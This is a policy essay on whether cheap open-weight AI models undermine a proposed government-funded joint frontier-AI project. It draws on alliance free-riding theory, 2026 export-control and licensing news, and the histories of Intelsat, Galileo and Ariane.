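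If members pay by formula, the loss of customer revenue raises every member's bill, so a country whose own customers left pays only part of the cost. In a project with nine equal members, for example, one country's public hospitals might pay €100 million a year for a service that costs the project €20 million to provide. If the hospitals switch to an open model that also costs €20 million to run, their country saves €80 million. The project loses €80 million that went towards development and bills each member about €9 million more. The country that switched is then about €71 million better off, at the expense of the other eight.

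Every member has the same incentive to switch. If all nine do, each country's health ministry keeps a saving of €80 million while its research ministry pays €80 million more, so no country gains. The project then loses its hospital customers, and governments must defend the whole sum as a contribution.

Private firms add to the pressure on member governments. The Blueprint offers members' firms guaranteed cheap access to a jointly built model, but this is worth less to a firm that already has a cheap alternative. Governments could require firms to buy from the project, but that would raise those firms' costs. Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes Chinese industry experts who make a similar point about American pressure on companies that use Chinese models. The Chinese state owns the newspaper and has an obvious interest in the argument, but any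 rule that steers firms away from a cheaper product does raise their costs.

Long funding commitments would delay these effects. A government that has promised money for seven years will probably keep paying while sales fall, then ask to pay a smaller share when the agreement comes up for renewal. By then, its ministers will have to explain why taxpayers should fund something that people can download free a few months later.

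### Why smaller members would leave the bill to larger ones

Governments might hesitate to pay even for a project they all wanted. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, explain why, using military defence as their main example. An army that deters an attack on one ally also protects the others, but each ally weighs the cost of more defence only against its own benefit. The alliance therefore spends too little overall, and the members that value defence most pay a larger share of the cost than they receive of the benefits.

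A small example shows how this would work for AI. Suppose a country with a stake a in advanced AI gains 2a√Q a year from a project with an annual budget of Q, both in billions of euros. The square root means that quadrupling the budget only doubles the gain. One more euro of budget brings the country a/√Q, so a country paying alone would stop at

Q = a²

A large country with a stake of 2 would pay €4 billion if it were the only funder, and a small one with a stake of 1 would pay €1 billion. But once the large country has paid €4 billion, another euro of funding is worth only 50 cents to the small country, so it pays nothing. Counting both countries' gains, the best budget would be €9 billion, so free riding leaves the project with less than half of that, all from the large country.

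Now suppose a free model from outside the alliance is as good as the one a €1 billion budget would produce, and the project gains nothing by building on it. The large country used to gain €8 billion from a €4 billion project. It now gets half of that from the free model, so the project adds only €4 billion, exactly what it costs. If the free model were any better, the large country would stop paying for the project alone.

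The two countries would still gain by paying together, because a €9 billion project would add €12 billion to the value they get from the free model. They would have reason to pay until the free model was as good as one built on a €2.25 billion budget. Free competition therefore makes a binding agreement on costs more valuable, but it also leaves each member with less to lose by breaking the agreement. If the small country owes €3 billion of the €9 billion, exclusion from the project would cost it €6 billion without a free model and €4 billion with one. These figures depend on the square-root formula, but a better free substitute makes exclusion a weaker threat under any similar formula.

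In 1964, the larger economies in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence. The United States spent 9.0%, Belgium 3.7% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across 14 members, Olson and Zeckhauser found a rank correlation of 0.49 between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That is a moderate correlation in a small group, and Portugal was an exception, spending 7.7% despite having the second-smallest economy.

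Portugal fits another part of the theory, that countries contribute more when part of the benefit is theirs alone. Its troops were suppressing the independence movement in Angola, which served a national aim as well as any alliance purpose. A joint AI project could use this incentive by placing data centres, research jobs and subcontracts in the countries that pay, as Belfield's F-35 model would. These benefits don't disappear when customers choose an open model. Under Forethought's plan, by contrast, countries in good standing can buy access and receive profits without investing.

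Assessed contributions would solve only part of the problem, because a government can pay late or not at all. Many members of the United Nations, especially smaller ones, failed to meet their quotas, and Olson and Zeckhauser warned that the growing American share threatened the organization's independence. Large members also have little bargaining power, because a large country that threatens to withdraw would lose more from the project's collapse than the small country it is pressuring.

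The theory has an exception for emergencies. Britain maintained its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as the United States supplied a growing share of the Allies' strength. If governments came to see frontier AI as a matter of national survival, they might likewise keep paying regardless of what others gave away. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* (2008) presents evidence against the broader claim that America's allies were free riders. The "lumpy goods" in its title also suggest a difference from the example above. A country that knows the project can't afford a training run without its money has a strong reason to stay, because half a training run is worth very little.

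### The case against relying on open models

In the Blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues concede that open models may be adequate for many commercial applications, but give four reasons why governments should not depend on them: licences can limit their use, security agencies may stop future releases, the leading developers' advantages will grow, and the cost of following them will rise. Events in 2026 support some of these reasons better than others.

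The memo's main example on licences is Meta's Llama, whose terms prohibit most military uses. That would matter to a defence ministry, but GLM-5.2, another open model, has an MIT licence with no such restriction. A ministry could use it for military planning if it trusted the model, although the next release may have a more restrictive licence.

According to a joint report of 20 November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, new licences from Chinese developers require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The two Republican chairmen call this the start of a "monetization phase", in which a model that was cheap to adopt becomes expensive to depend on. They also say leading Chinese developers are surviving heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidized computing. If that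 is right, free Chinese models may remain available after private investors would have stopped funding them, but their supply will depend on the Chinese government's decisions.

The chairmen compare the situation to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers, many of them small and rural, bought it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. That is less than the Blueprint's $6.6 billion projection for a single leading training run in 2028, so even a costly removal could be cheaper than staying at the frontier. The comparison may understate the problem, because a model that companies have adapted, renamed and built into other products is much harder to find than a radio mast.

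Replacing a model can also take time. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model would take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). But that estimate covers a single model embedded in a larger system. If the model's developer changed the licence on the next version, DoorDash could normally keep running the old one while it looked for a replacement. A customer of a closed supplier can't do this once the supplier withdraws the model.

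### Whether governments will stop future releases

As its second reason, the Blueprint predicts that security agencies will block open releases once models become dangerous enough, leaving free models further behind. China took a step in that direction on 16 October 2026, when its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The ministries took comments until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers at once, including sales of ownership to foreigners and licences to use Chinese technology abroad.

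The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. It also excludes access through APIs, websites and apps, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Beijing would therefore gain some control over a model before its release, but none over copies already on foreign servers. A government can ignore the draft if it wants to use an existing Chinese open model, but not if it is counting on next year's model.

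China could adopt a stricter policy. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The Trivium China Podcast described Beijing as moving to restrict the spread of its open models abroad at the same time as Washington was moving to restrict their entry into the United States.

So far, registration has not stopped the releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites an account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The same account told AI companies they could continue their commercial plans "as usual", Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three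 weeks after the draft appeared.

Dangerous capabilities have not stopped releases either. In September 2026, an American frontier developer found that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that anyone could strip the open model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing. If security agencies were going to block any release on these grounds, this was a likely one. The Blueprint's prediction may still come true, because the episode gives both governments a stronger reason to act next time.

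Only some of the House chairmen's recommendations would help a joint project. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, which would leave more customers looking for a trusted supplier. But the chairmen also recommend a national initiative to build American open-weight models. If it succeeded, it would replace the open models most likely to disappear under Beijing's restrictions. Customers could then download a trusted model instead of buying one from the project, and allied governments would find it harder to defend their contributions.

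### Whether followers pay more in the end

The Blueprint's third reason is that frontier AI tends towards natural monopoly, a market that one or a few companies can serve most cheaply because development costs so much and each additional customer costs so little. Abecassis and colleagues cite the $500 billion Stargate data-centre programme and Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic as signs that insiders expect lasting advantages rather than commoditization. Leading companies' revenue and spending have since grown enormously, but Epoch's measurements give only weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. Amazon has also released a near-frontier open model, so its investment in Anthropic is weaker evidence of its expectations than Abecassis and colleagues assumed.

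The monopoly argument also creates a problem for the project. If leaders' advantages grow by themselves, a partnership that starts late faces the same barrier as anyone who relies on open models, and must spend billions to overcome it. The argument supports a joint project only if the advantages are large enough to keep free models behind but small enough for a new entrant to overcome. The memo suggests that members might catch up by betting on new methods instead of matching the leaders' scale. Open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have used that strategy successfully, but they publish the results, which governments can use without funding a joint project.

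The last reason to keep paying is that following the frontier gets more expensive over time. Frontier countries earn money that they can reinvest, while companies elsewhere work less efficiently with older models. The gap could grow quickly if AI systems start doing AI research better than people. A country that trains its own second-best models also needs continual subsidies to stay close behind, while one that downloads them avoids that expense but depends on others continuing to pay.

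Efficiency losses could be the largest part, but their size depends on how much of the gain from better AI requires the newest model. For a rough estimate, suppose better AI adds 1% a year to the output of a $20 trillion economy, roughly the size of the European Union's. If companies there always use models that are six months old, output is about 0.5%, or $100 billion a year, lower than it could be. That exceeds the $66 billion that research computing might cost in 2028. But if only a tenth of the gains need the newest model, in line with what Tinder's technology chief said about the company's own tasks, the loss is $10 billion a year and the project costs far more than it saves.

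Even the $10 billion figure holds only if the countries can't buy the best American models. As long as they can, they face no six-month delay, and the project is insurance against losing access. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* gives reasons to want this insurance: foreign suppliers can restrict access at any time, and foreign law governs how they protect data. But a country with the computers to run an open model would fall back only a few months if it were cut off, instead of losing AI altogether. The insurance is therefore worth less to a government that has prepared in this way, and doing so costs much less than a frontier laboratory.

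That calculation leaves out military uses, where being a few months behind an adversary might matter more than any effect on output. It also leaves out bargaining power, which the Blueprint counts among the main benefits of a partnership. Governments that join for these reasons could reasonably keep paying after most commercial customers have left.

### Spending the money on adoption instead

Governments could instead spend public money on using AI well. They could pay for computers to run models, engineers to adapt them and help for the organizations that adopt them. Any country needs much of this anyway. Even a jointly trained model would need national computing capacity to run it, so that capacity is useful whether or not the project succeeds. Early spending on adoption also makes sense if organizations take years to change how they work, because a hospital that takes three years to install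 a model gains little from one that is six months newer.

American companies can do a lot with free models. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. One version also summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. IANS reports that neither company has paid the developers anything. All their spending on the models goes to computers and staff, which an adoption programme would fund with public money.

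Some governments have taken this route. AI Singapore, a national programme, builds the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. It based earlier versions on open models from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 it released one based on Qwen. Singapore gets models that suit its region without paying for a full training run, but it depends on foreign companies for the next base model. South Korea's government, by contrast, treated independence as part of what it was paying for. In January 2026, its science ministry dropped the internet company Naver from a publicly funded competition to build a national model because Naver's entry used parameters from a Qwen component.

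The European Commission has been funding both approaches. Its Apply AI strategy of October 2025 aimed to mobilize about €1 billion for adoption in industry and the public sector, a tenth of the public money available for the AI gigafactories. The gigafactories could also run open models, so the Commission can build them without deciding whether Europe needs its own frontier developer.

In Smalley's account of the House report, Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, expects companies and utilities to choose whatever costs less upfront and ignore security, as they did with earlier Chinese technology. This weakens the case for adoption, because a government that only subsidized adoption could speed up that choice. The government could reduce the risk by paying for security testing and keeping copies of several models from different countries, but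 it would still have little influence over how anyone trains the next model.

In the Blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership would be worthwhile even if it never reached the frontier, because it would attract researchers, collect good data and build useful infrastructure. An adoption programme could deliver many of these benefits. The Blueprint accepts that only models competitive with the frontier would reduce members' vulnerability to foreign suppliers. That protection therefore has to justify the extra cost of a frontier project.

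Voters may value the protection less than defence ministries do. A finance minister would learn little about this from general support for "sovereign AI", because respondents can approve of independence without giving anything up. Pollsters would learn more by telling people the yearly cost and that a free model a few months older is available, then asking which public services they would give up to pay for the newer one.

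## How Intelsat, Galileo and Ariane fared against cheaper rivals

Three joint space ventures have faced rivals that were cheaper or free. Intelsat ran the first global network of communications satellites, Galileo is Europe's satellite navigation system, and Ariane is Europe's family of large launch rockets. Governments expected customers to cover much of the cost of each. Governments eventually privatized Intelsat, took over the full cost of building Galileo and subsidized Ariane.

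### Intelsat

Intelsat's members invested in proportion to the capacity they used. Each country chose one organization, usually its state telephone company, to buy satellite capacity and resell it at home. In 1999, 22% of Intelsat's traffic went to or from the United States, so the American member, a private company called COMSAT, had to supply about 22% of the capital and held about 22% of the votes on the board. Intelsat set its usage charges high enough to pay members a return on their capital. The White House's *Towards Competition in International Satellite Services* puts that return at an average of 15.9% a year from 1973 to 1991.

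The agreement that made Intelsat permanent in 1971 also protected it from competitors. Governments then saw a single worldwide system as the most efficient arrangement, according to GAO's *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry* (2005), testimony by the US Congress's auditors. Under Article XIV(d), a member had to consult Intelsat before using other satellites for international public telecommunications. The other system had to be technically compatible with Intelsat's and could not cause it "significant economic harm". Supporters of the rule feared that rivals would take the busiest routes and leave Intelsat with the unprofitable ones. Intelsat could not drop those routes, because it had to serve every country and charge the same price for the same service everywhere.

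The protection was weaker than it sounded. The agreement never defined how much harm was "significant", as the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) complained in a 1985 order republished by JAXA, Japan's space agency. In *Communication Breakdown?*, a legal history of the privatization, Katkin (2005) adds that Intelsat probably could not enforce a refusal against a determined member. In practice, Intelsat approved several regional systems, including Western Europe's Eutelsat in 1979 and later Southeast Asia's Palapa and the Middle East's Arabsat.

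The United States had pushed hardest for a single system, but it later opened Intelsat's main routes to competition. In the 1964 negotiations, American officials wanted every member to rely on Intelsat, while European governments wanted the freedom to build their own satellites. By 1984, five American companies had applied to compete with Intelsat, and that November President Reagan decided that the national interest required separate systems. Schwartz (1986), in *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?*, argues that the policy changed because American officials, who had once judged satellite policy by its effect on the whole world, now gave more weight to the needs of heavy users.

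In January 1985, every Intelsat member except the United States supported a resolution urging countries not to take part in rival satellite systems across the Atlantic. But Intelsat did not use Article XIV(d) to block those systems. That July, the FCC conditionally approved three of the five applications. It let the newcomers carry television and private company networks but kept them out of the public telephone network, which was Intelsat's main business. The FCC concluded in its order, republished by JAXA, that Intelsat was unlikely to suffer significant economic harm with those limits in place.

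One of the applicants, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite in 1988. By 1989 it had at least half the market for video transmission between the United States and Latin America, according to *Does Intelsat Face Effective Competition in the Provision of its Services?*, an unfinished 1996 draft by the economists Pfeifenberger and Houthakker. Television was one of the services the FCC had opened to rivals. PanAmSat's video revenue grew by an average of 64% a year until 1995.

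Fibre-optic cables did more damage, and Article XIV(d) gave no protection against them because it covered only satellites. AT&T completed the first transatlantic fibre cable in 1988. By the mid-1990s, the largest cable systems had as much capacity as six of the largest communications satellites, at the same or a lower cost per circuit. On the American ocean routes where cables competed, Intelsat's share of telephone and private-line capacity in use fell from 60–85% in 1988 to about 25% in 1993. Many of the telephone companies that owned Intelsat had also invested in the cables, so they could profit when traffic moved from Intelsat to cable.

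Intelsat could not make up for this by charging more where it had no competitor. Only about 6% of the telephone and private-line circuits in use to and from the United States went to countries that the cables did not reach. The equal-price rule also meant that Intelsat could not cut prices on busy routes without cutting them on the others. Forethought judges that poorer countries would have paid much more without the rule. A joint AI project that promised all its members the same price would also give up the extra income from charging more to customers who had no alternative.

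Even so, Intelsat did not run out of money. Demand for international communications grew quickly, and in the mid-1990s Intelsat was earning close to its 20% target return. In March 1997, it raised the level of harm at which it would object to a rival "to infinity" (Lyall, 1998, *Developments in International Telecommunications*). In effect, it stopped objecting to rivals on these grounds, because it considered itself healthy enough to do without the protection. Like OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, it had lost a large part of a growing market but was still making sales.

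Intelsat's members changed its structure because they thought it could not keep up with competitors. In 1998 they moved five satellites into a separate company, New Skies, to sell video and multimedia services, where competition was strong. Intelsat's director general told the US Congress that year that decisions required consensus among 143 member countries and their telephone companies. The board later added that prices responded slowly to the market, that competitors could watch Intelsat make decisions, and that Intelsat had limited access to outside capital. It also complained about the rule that tied each member's investment to its usage. When a member moved its traffic to a cable, it owed Intelsat less capital, and the other members had to take up its share.

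The members resolved in 1999 to turn Intelsat into an ordinary company. Congress added pressure in March 2000 with a law that barred Intelsat from expanding its American services until it privatized, and threatened to end many of its existing ones if it missed the deadlines. The members formally approved the privatization that November, SpaceNews reports. On 18 July 2001, Intelsat transferred almost all its assets to a new company in Bermuda and lost its tax exemption, according to *Tax Policy*, a report written for Congress. Private investors bought the satellite fleet for $5 billion in 2005.

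Governments kept a small treaty organization, ITSO, which owns no satellites but supervises Intelsat's promise to keep every country connected and limit prices for the poorest and most dependent ones. ITSO's income is not secure. Its *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025) lists "securing minimum funding levels" among the questions its members were still discussing more than twenty years later.

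Forethought names the end of the Cold War as another cause of the privatization. The United States had founded Intelsat partly to keep developing countries out of a Soviet network, and that motive disappeared around 1990. But Reagan opened the market in 1984, and the first PanAmSat satellite and the first Atlantic fibre cable followed in 1988. The end of the Cold War therefore cannot explain why Intelsat lost its protection, or most of the traffic it lost early on. It may explain why the United States then pushed for full privatization instead of letting a smaller Intelsat continue. Many countries were also selling their state telephone companies, so some governments no longer held a stake in Intelsat through them, and by 2000 private companies held about 70% of its equity.

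A joint AI project could lose its founding purpose in the same way. If governments set it up to stay ahead of a rival country, they might lose interest when relations improved, regardless of its sales.

### Galileo

Galileo competed from the beginning with the American Global Positioning System (GPS), which the US government paid for and anyone with a receiver could use for free. Galileo would also offer a free basic signal, but its operator hoped to earn money from specialized services, such as an encrypted signal with better accuracy and a protected one for emergency services, security forces and the military.

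In 2000, the European Commission estimated that designing, testing and deploying Galileo would cost €3.3 billion, of which governments would pay €1.8 billion. European governments then decided that private companies should pay at least two thirds of the deployment cost and recover the money through a long concession to run the system. Private money would therefore have covered about 46% of the total. The Commission expected Galileo to need no further subsidies from 2007.

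Galileo's revenue was only ever a forecast, so it had no existing sales to lose. The European Commission's *Galileo at a Cross-Road* (2007) predicts that the worldwide market for satellite navigation services will be worth about €450 billion a year from 2025. But it assumes that Galileo itself will bring in only about €10 billion between 2007 and 2030, most of it towards the end. That averages about €0.4 billion a year, or roughly a thousandth of the predicted annual market. A company selling car navigation can build its product on a free signal and keep the income. The developer of a frontier model could have the same problem if companies can build most of their products on free models.

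Eight companies, including Airbus's parent EADS, Alcatel and Thales, began negotiating for the concession in January 2006, after two competing groups had merged. A year later the talks stalled. The companies wanted the European Union to cover the risk that revenue would fall short. In May 2007, the Commission compared that arrangement with two others in which the public would buy more of the satellites itself:

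| Option | Public budget, 2007–2013 | Total public commitment to 2030 | Net public cost in present value | Full service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with the consortium | €2.4 billion | €11–12 billion | about €1.8 billion | Mid-2014 |
| Buy 18 satellites publicly, leave 12 to a private partner | €3.0 billion | €10–11 billion | about €2.2 billion | End of 2013 |
| Buy all 30 satellites publicly | €3.4 billion | €9–10 billion | about €1.0 billion | End of 2012 |

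The present-value column discounts later payments and subtracts the revenue the public would keep. Buying everything publicly required another €1 billion at the start but cost least over the full period. Private partners would have borrowed money and expected a profit, and governments would have had to guarantee enough income to cover both. Since the companies would not accept most of the risk on reasonable terms, governments would have paid for private finance while keeping most of the risk.

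Governments chose full public funding later that year. Inside GNSS's *Galileo's Plan B (and C)* put the additional cost to taxpayers at €2.4–3 billion. According to the Irish Times' *Consortium loses way on Galileo satellite navigation project*, the transport commissioner, Jacques Barrot, defended the cost of €400 million a year by comparing it to the price of about 400 kilometres of motorway. He also predicted that Galileo would eventually earn enough to repay the extra public money.

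The European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009) shows that the loss of private money caused only part of the increase in the public bill. By 2007, the estimated cost of building the system had risen from €3.3 billion to €5.6 billion, and the public would pay all of it. Replacing the private money added about €1.5 billion to the public bill, and the higher cost added another €2.3 billion. Governments also had to plan for about €5.3 billion in running and replacement costs up to 2030.

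The auditors blame much of the failure on poor preparation. The Commission had not worked out in advance how the public and private sides could realistically share the risks, and it never calculated what an ordinary public purchase would cost. The companies would have had to take responsibility for satellites that the European Space Agency (ESA) had designed, and no established insurance covered claims from people harmed by a faulty signal.

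In the second half of 2005, member states blocked both the negotiations and the technical work on Galileo while they argued over who should join the consortium and where to put control centres and headquarters. They settled the argument by adding facilities. The auditors attribute a delay of four and a half months and €103 million in extra costs to the dispute and its settlement. Spain later demanded its own control centre when Germany and Italy already had one each.

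These disputes explain the delays better than they explain the investors' caution. GPS was already free when governments approved the plan, so its price alone can't explain the collapse in 2007. But free GPS made it hard to say what anyone would pay for Galileo, and a planned GPS upgrade would soon add more free services. The auditors compare Galileo with Skynet, a British military satellite system also run with private partners, which had the Ministry of Defence as a reliable paying customer. Galileo's investors did not know how much European public bodies would use even the protected signal. A firm public order might have kept them in the project despite free GPS. A joint AI project in the same position would gain more from signed public contracts than from an optimistic forecast of private demand.

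After the commercial plan failed, the Commission justified Galileo on strategic grounds. Satellite navigation was becoming essential to transport, finance and emergency services, and without Galileo Europe would depend on systems run by the United States, Russia or China. Supporters pointed out that the United States could switch GPS off for civilian users or start charging for it. Galileo began its first services in December 2016. It now provides free positioning worldwide, a protected signal for governments and help in locating people in distress. The EU also decided to give away the high-accuracy signal it had once planned to sell.

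### Ariane

European governments paid to develop the Ariane rockets through ESA, and Arianespace sold launches to satellite operators worldwide. Europe's governments launch few satellites of their own, but commercial orders kept the factories and launch site busy, which spread their fixed costs over more flights. Arianespace launched 13 satellites in 1995, according to Pfeifenberger and Houthakker. They count about 50 communications satellites launched worldwide in 1994 and 1995 together, so Arianespace's share was probably around half.

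The American company SpaceX undercut Ariane. In the 2010s, SpaceX advertised a Falcon 9 launch for about $60 million, while an Ariane 5 launch cost well over €100 million. The difference for each customer was smaller than these prices suggest, because an Ariane 5 usually carried two large satellites. In December 2013, SpaceX launched its first commercial satellite towards geostationary orbit, where most large communications satellites operate. It began reusing the main stages of its rockets in 2017.

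In 2023, Ariane 5 flew twice before it retired, while SpaceX's Falcon rockets flew 96 times. Most of the Falcon flights carried SpaceX's own Starlink internet satellites, so those were not launches that Arianespace had lost. Ariane also declined for reasons other than price. Satellite operators ordered fewer large geostationary satellites in the late 2010s, and SpaceX had steady income from NASA and the US military.

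Governments started subsidizing Ariane before SpaceX had a rocket to sell. After a launch failure in 2002 and a slump in commercial orders, ESA's members agreed to about €960 million of support for 2005–2009 through the European Guaranteed Access to Space programme. In December 2014, they approved a new rocket, Ariane 6, which was supposed to cost up to half as much per launch as Ariane 5. It first flew in July 2024, four years late.

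The members had already agreed in November 2023 to pay up to €340 million a year to support Ariane 6's flights from the 16th to the 42nd, in return for cost cuts by the manufacturers. At nine launches a year, that would be about €38 million per launch. Ariane 6 did have large commercial orders, including 18 launches that Amazon booked in 2022 for its satellite internet network. Because that network competes with SpaceX's Starlink, Amazon had a reason not to depend entirely on SpaceX for launches. Spellbook had the same reason not to depend entirely on Anthropic.

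Guaranteed access to space is now the main argument for the subsidy, and events in 2024 made it more convincing. Ariane 5 had retired, Ariane 6 was not ready, and Russian rockets had been unavailable to Europe since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The EU had to launch four Galileo satellites on rockets from SpaceX, an American company, although it had built Galileo to avoid relying on American satellites.

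### Why governments left one and paid for two

European governments paid more of the cost of Galileo and Ariane when customers failed to cover it, but Intelsat's members privatized their system while it was still profitable. Weak sales alone therefore do not predict whether governments will leave, and governments seem to have cared more about who controlled the alternative.

By 2000, many companies in many countries operated the cables and satellites that competed with Intelsat. A country whose government gave up its share could still make international calls, and ITSO's supervision protected the countries with the fewest choices. Galileo's main alternative belonged to the American government, and Ariane's belonged mostly to one American company. If Europe had closed either programme, it would have lost its own supplier and had little choice of replacement.

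Open-weight models are more like Intelsat's competitors, because several companies publish them and any host can run them. The best closed models are more like GPS or the Falcon 9, because a few American companies control them. A government that thinks open models are good enough could leave a joint project as safely as Intelsat's members left theirs, but one that thinks it needs the newest capabilities would have more reason to keep paying. The same government might think open models are good enough for its hospitals but that its armed forces need the newest capabilities.

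Some American companies wanted to compete with Intelsat, and the United States opened the market for them and later led the campaign to privatize the organization. Forethought's modern version of Intelsat would give a majority stake to the United States, which is also home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its treaty would restrict those companies more tightly than Article XIV(d) restricted satellites, but the original protection also depended on the largest member wanting to keep it. Forethought's historical study mainly covers Intelsat's early years, when it had almost no competition.

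Intelsat reached worldwide coverage in 1969, five years after its founding, and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. It had largely achieved its purpose before cheaper rivals arrived. A joint AI project might not have as much time, because its cheaper rivals already exist.

### Whether the pressure made them race

None of the three quickly built something much more capable to win customers back. Intelsat's satellites were generally less powerful and less specialized than its competitors'. Its board also complained that its owners' unlimited liability led to cautious commercial decisions. Members who would have to pay for any losses had little reason to approve expensive, risky new technology. Intelsat responded to competition mainly by changing its ownership.

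In 2007, the Commission rejected a smaller, cheaper version of Galileo because the redesign would take time and leave the system weak against the upgraded GPS. It wanted all 30 satellites in service by the end of 2012 and warned that each delay would reduce revenue. Even the first services did not start until four years after that date. Governments had accepted the argument for speed, but technical problems and divided management had already delayed the programme by five years.

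Ariane's owners ordered a new generation of rocket, Ariane 6, but they cared more about making it cheaper than making it better. In 2014 they chose a single-use design, a year before SpaceX first landed the main stage of an orbital rocket. The choice was easier to defend then, because nobody yet knew how much reuse would save. By the time Ariane 6 flew, SpaceX had reused its rockets hundreds of times. Europe has since funded experiments with reusable rockets to try to catch up.

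This is some evidence that a joint project might respond to cheap competition too slowly to race, even if its managers wanted to. It is weaker evidence about AI than about rockets. Governments that need ten years to agree on and build a launcher might still train a new model in one year, since they would not have to design a new factory each time.

### How far the comparison goes

These three cases are a small sample from one industry, and the ventures had many members in common. All three also faced a cheaper rival, so they make joint ventures look worse than a random selection would. Airbus, by contrast, grew from a newcomer into the world's largest maker of airliners. European governments helped pay for its early aircraft with loans that it repaid from sales. Its main competitor, Boeing, also had to charge enough to cover the cost of developing each aircraft, whereas a company that hosts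 open-weight models does not have to cover the cost of developing them.

Open AI models differ from satellites and cables mainly because they can be copied. Intelsat's rivals needed years and large sums to take its customers, since PanAmSat had to buy and launch every satellite and AT&T had to lay every cable. Companies that host an open model avoid that delay and expense. GPS is closer to an open model, because serving another user costs almost nothing. But the United States can switch off or degrade the GPS signal, while no developer can do that to a downloaded model. Independence was therefore a stronger reason to build Galileo than it would be to build a frontier model that only protected governments against losing access.

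Galileo can also be useful without being better than GPS. Under a 2004 agreement, the EU and the United States made their free signals compatible, so a phone can combine satellites from both systems to find its position more reliably. A company can similarly use two AI models to check each other's work, but it has to pay for both, and a second model that is worse at the task may add little.

Satellites also become outdated more slowly than AI models. Intelsat's share on the busiest routes took five years to fall to about a quarter, while open models now match a new frontier model within months. Governments could pay to build Galileo once and then mostly pay to run it and replace worn-out satellites. A joint AI project would have to pay to train each new generation of models. At the Blueprint's projected price, one leading training run in 2028 would cost about as much as the 2007 estimate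 for building all of Galileo.

Governments also spent little on these rescues by the standards of frontier AI. The EU's preferred plan for Galileo needed €3.4 billion over seven years, or about €0.5 billion a year, and the subsidy for Ariane 6 is smaller still. The $66 billion that research computing might cost in 2028 would be more than a hundred times Galileo's yearly budget. European governments have shown that they will pay about €0.5 billion a year for independence, but they have not yet had to decide whether to pay a hundred times as much.

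## When lost sales would push the project to race

A joint project that lost customers to free models could try to win them back by building a better model sooner. Intelsat, Galileo and Ariane did not manage this, but each needed years to build anything new, while AI developers release models every few months. Whether hurrying would bring in more money depends on how the followers respond when the project speeds up or slows down.

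### Three ways followers could respond

Dividing Epoch AI's average gap of 8 index points by its average lag of four months gives a pace of 2 points a month. This works for an illustration but is faster than real progress. The frontier rose from 150.0 points in August 2025 to 159.4 in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month.

Suppose the project leads by 8 points, improves by 2 points a month and considers halving its pace.

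With a fixed lag, followers reach each level four months after the project does. The gap is the project's pace multiplied by four months, so halving the pace eventually halves the gap, from 8 points to 4. Any income that depends on the gap then gives the project a reason to go faster.

In the fixed-gap case, followers copy each release but can get no closer than 8 points behind, perhaps because distillation transfers only part of a model's ability. This gap stays the same however fast the project moves, so the project could slow down without losing its premium.

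If followers progress independently of the project, they improve by 2 points a month. If the project then improves by only 1 point a month, it loses its whole lead in eight months.

The table shows the project's lead in index points after a year at each pace.

| How followers advance | 1 point a month | 2 points a month | 3 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag of four months | 4 | 8 | 12 |
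| Fixed gap of 8 points | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Independent progress at 2 points a month | −4 | 8 | 20 |

After slowing down, the project would lose half its lead before it could tell whether its followers trailed it by a fixed lag or progressed independently. Followers with a fixed lag would spend the next four months catching up with models that the project had built at its old pace, so in both cases its lead would shrink by a point a month, from 8 to 4. The lead would then stay at 4 if the lag was fixed, or keep falling if the followers were progressing independently.

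A fixed gap fits the evidence worst. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Alibaba's open Qwen3 model was about 4 points behind on Epoch's index. By April 2026, the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 was about 8 points. Each score is uncertain by several points, so this is weak evidence on its own. But the gap in hacking ability also widened. Closed models made an unusually large jump in April 2026, and a Z.ai model reached a comparable level about five months later. If the gap were fixed, followers would have jumped almost as soon as the leaders did.

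A fixed lag fits better, and distillation helps explain it, since followers cannot train on a model's outputs until they can use the model. But this ties followers to the project's pace only if they copy the project's models. If the project halved its pace while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept theirs, open-weight developers could train on those companies' models instead, and their progress would not depend on the project's. A project with frontier competitors therefore has more reason to hurry than one that a treaty has made the only frontier developer.

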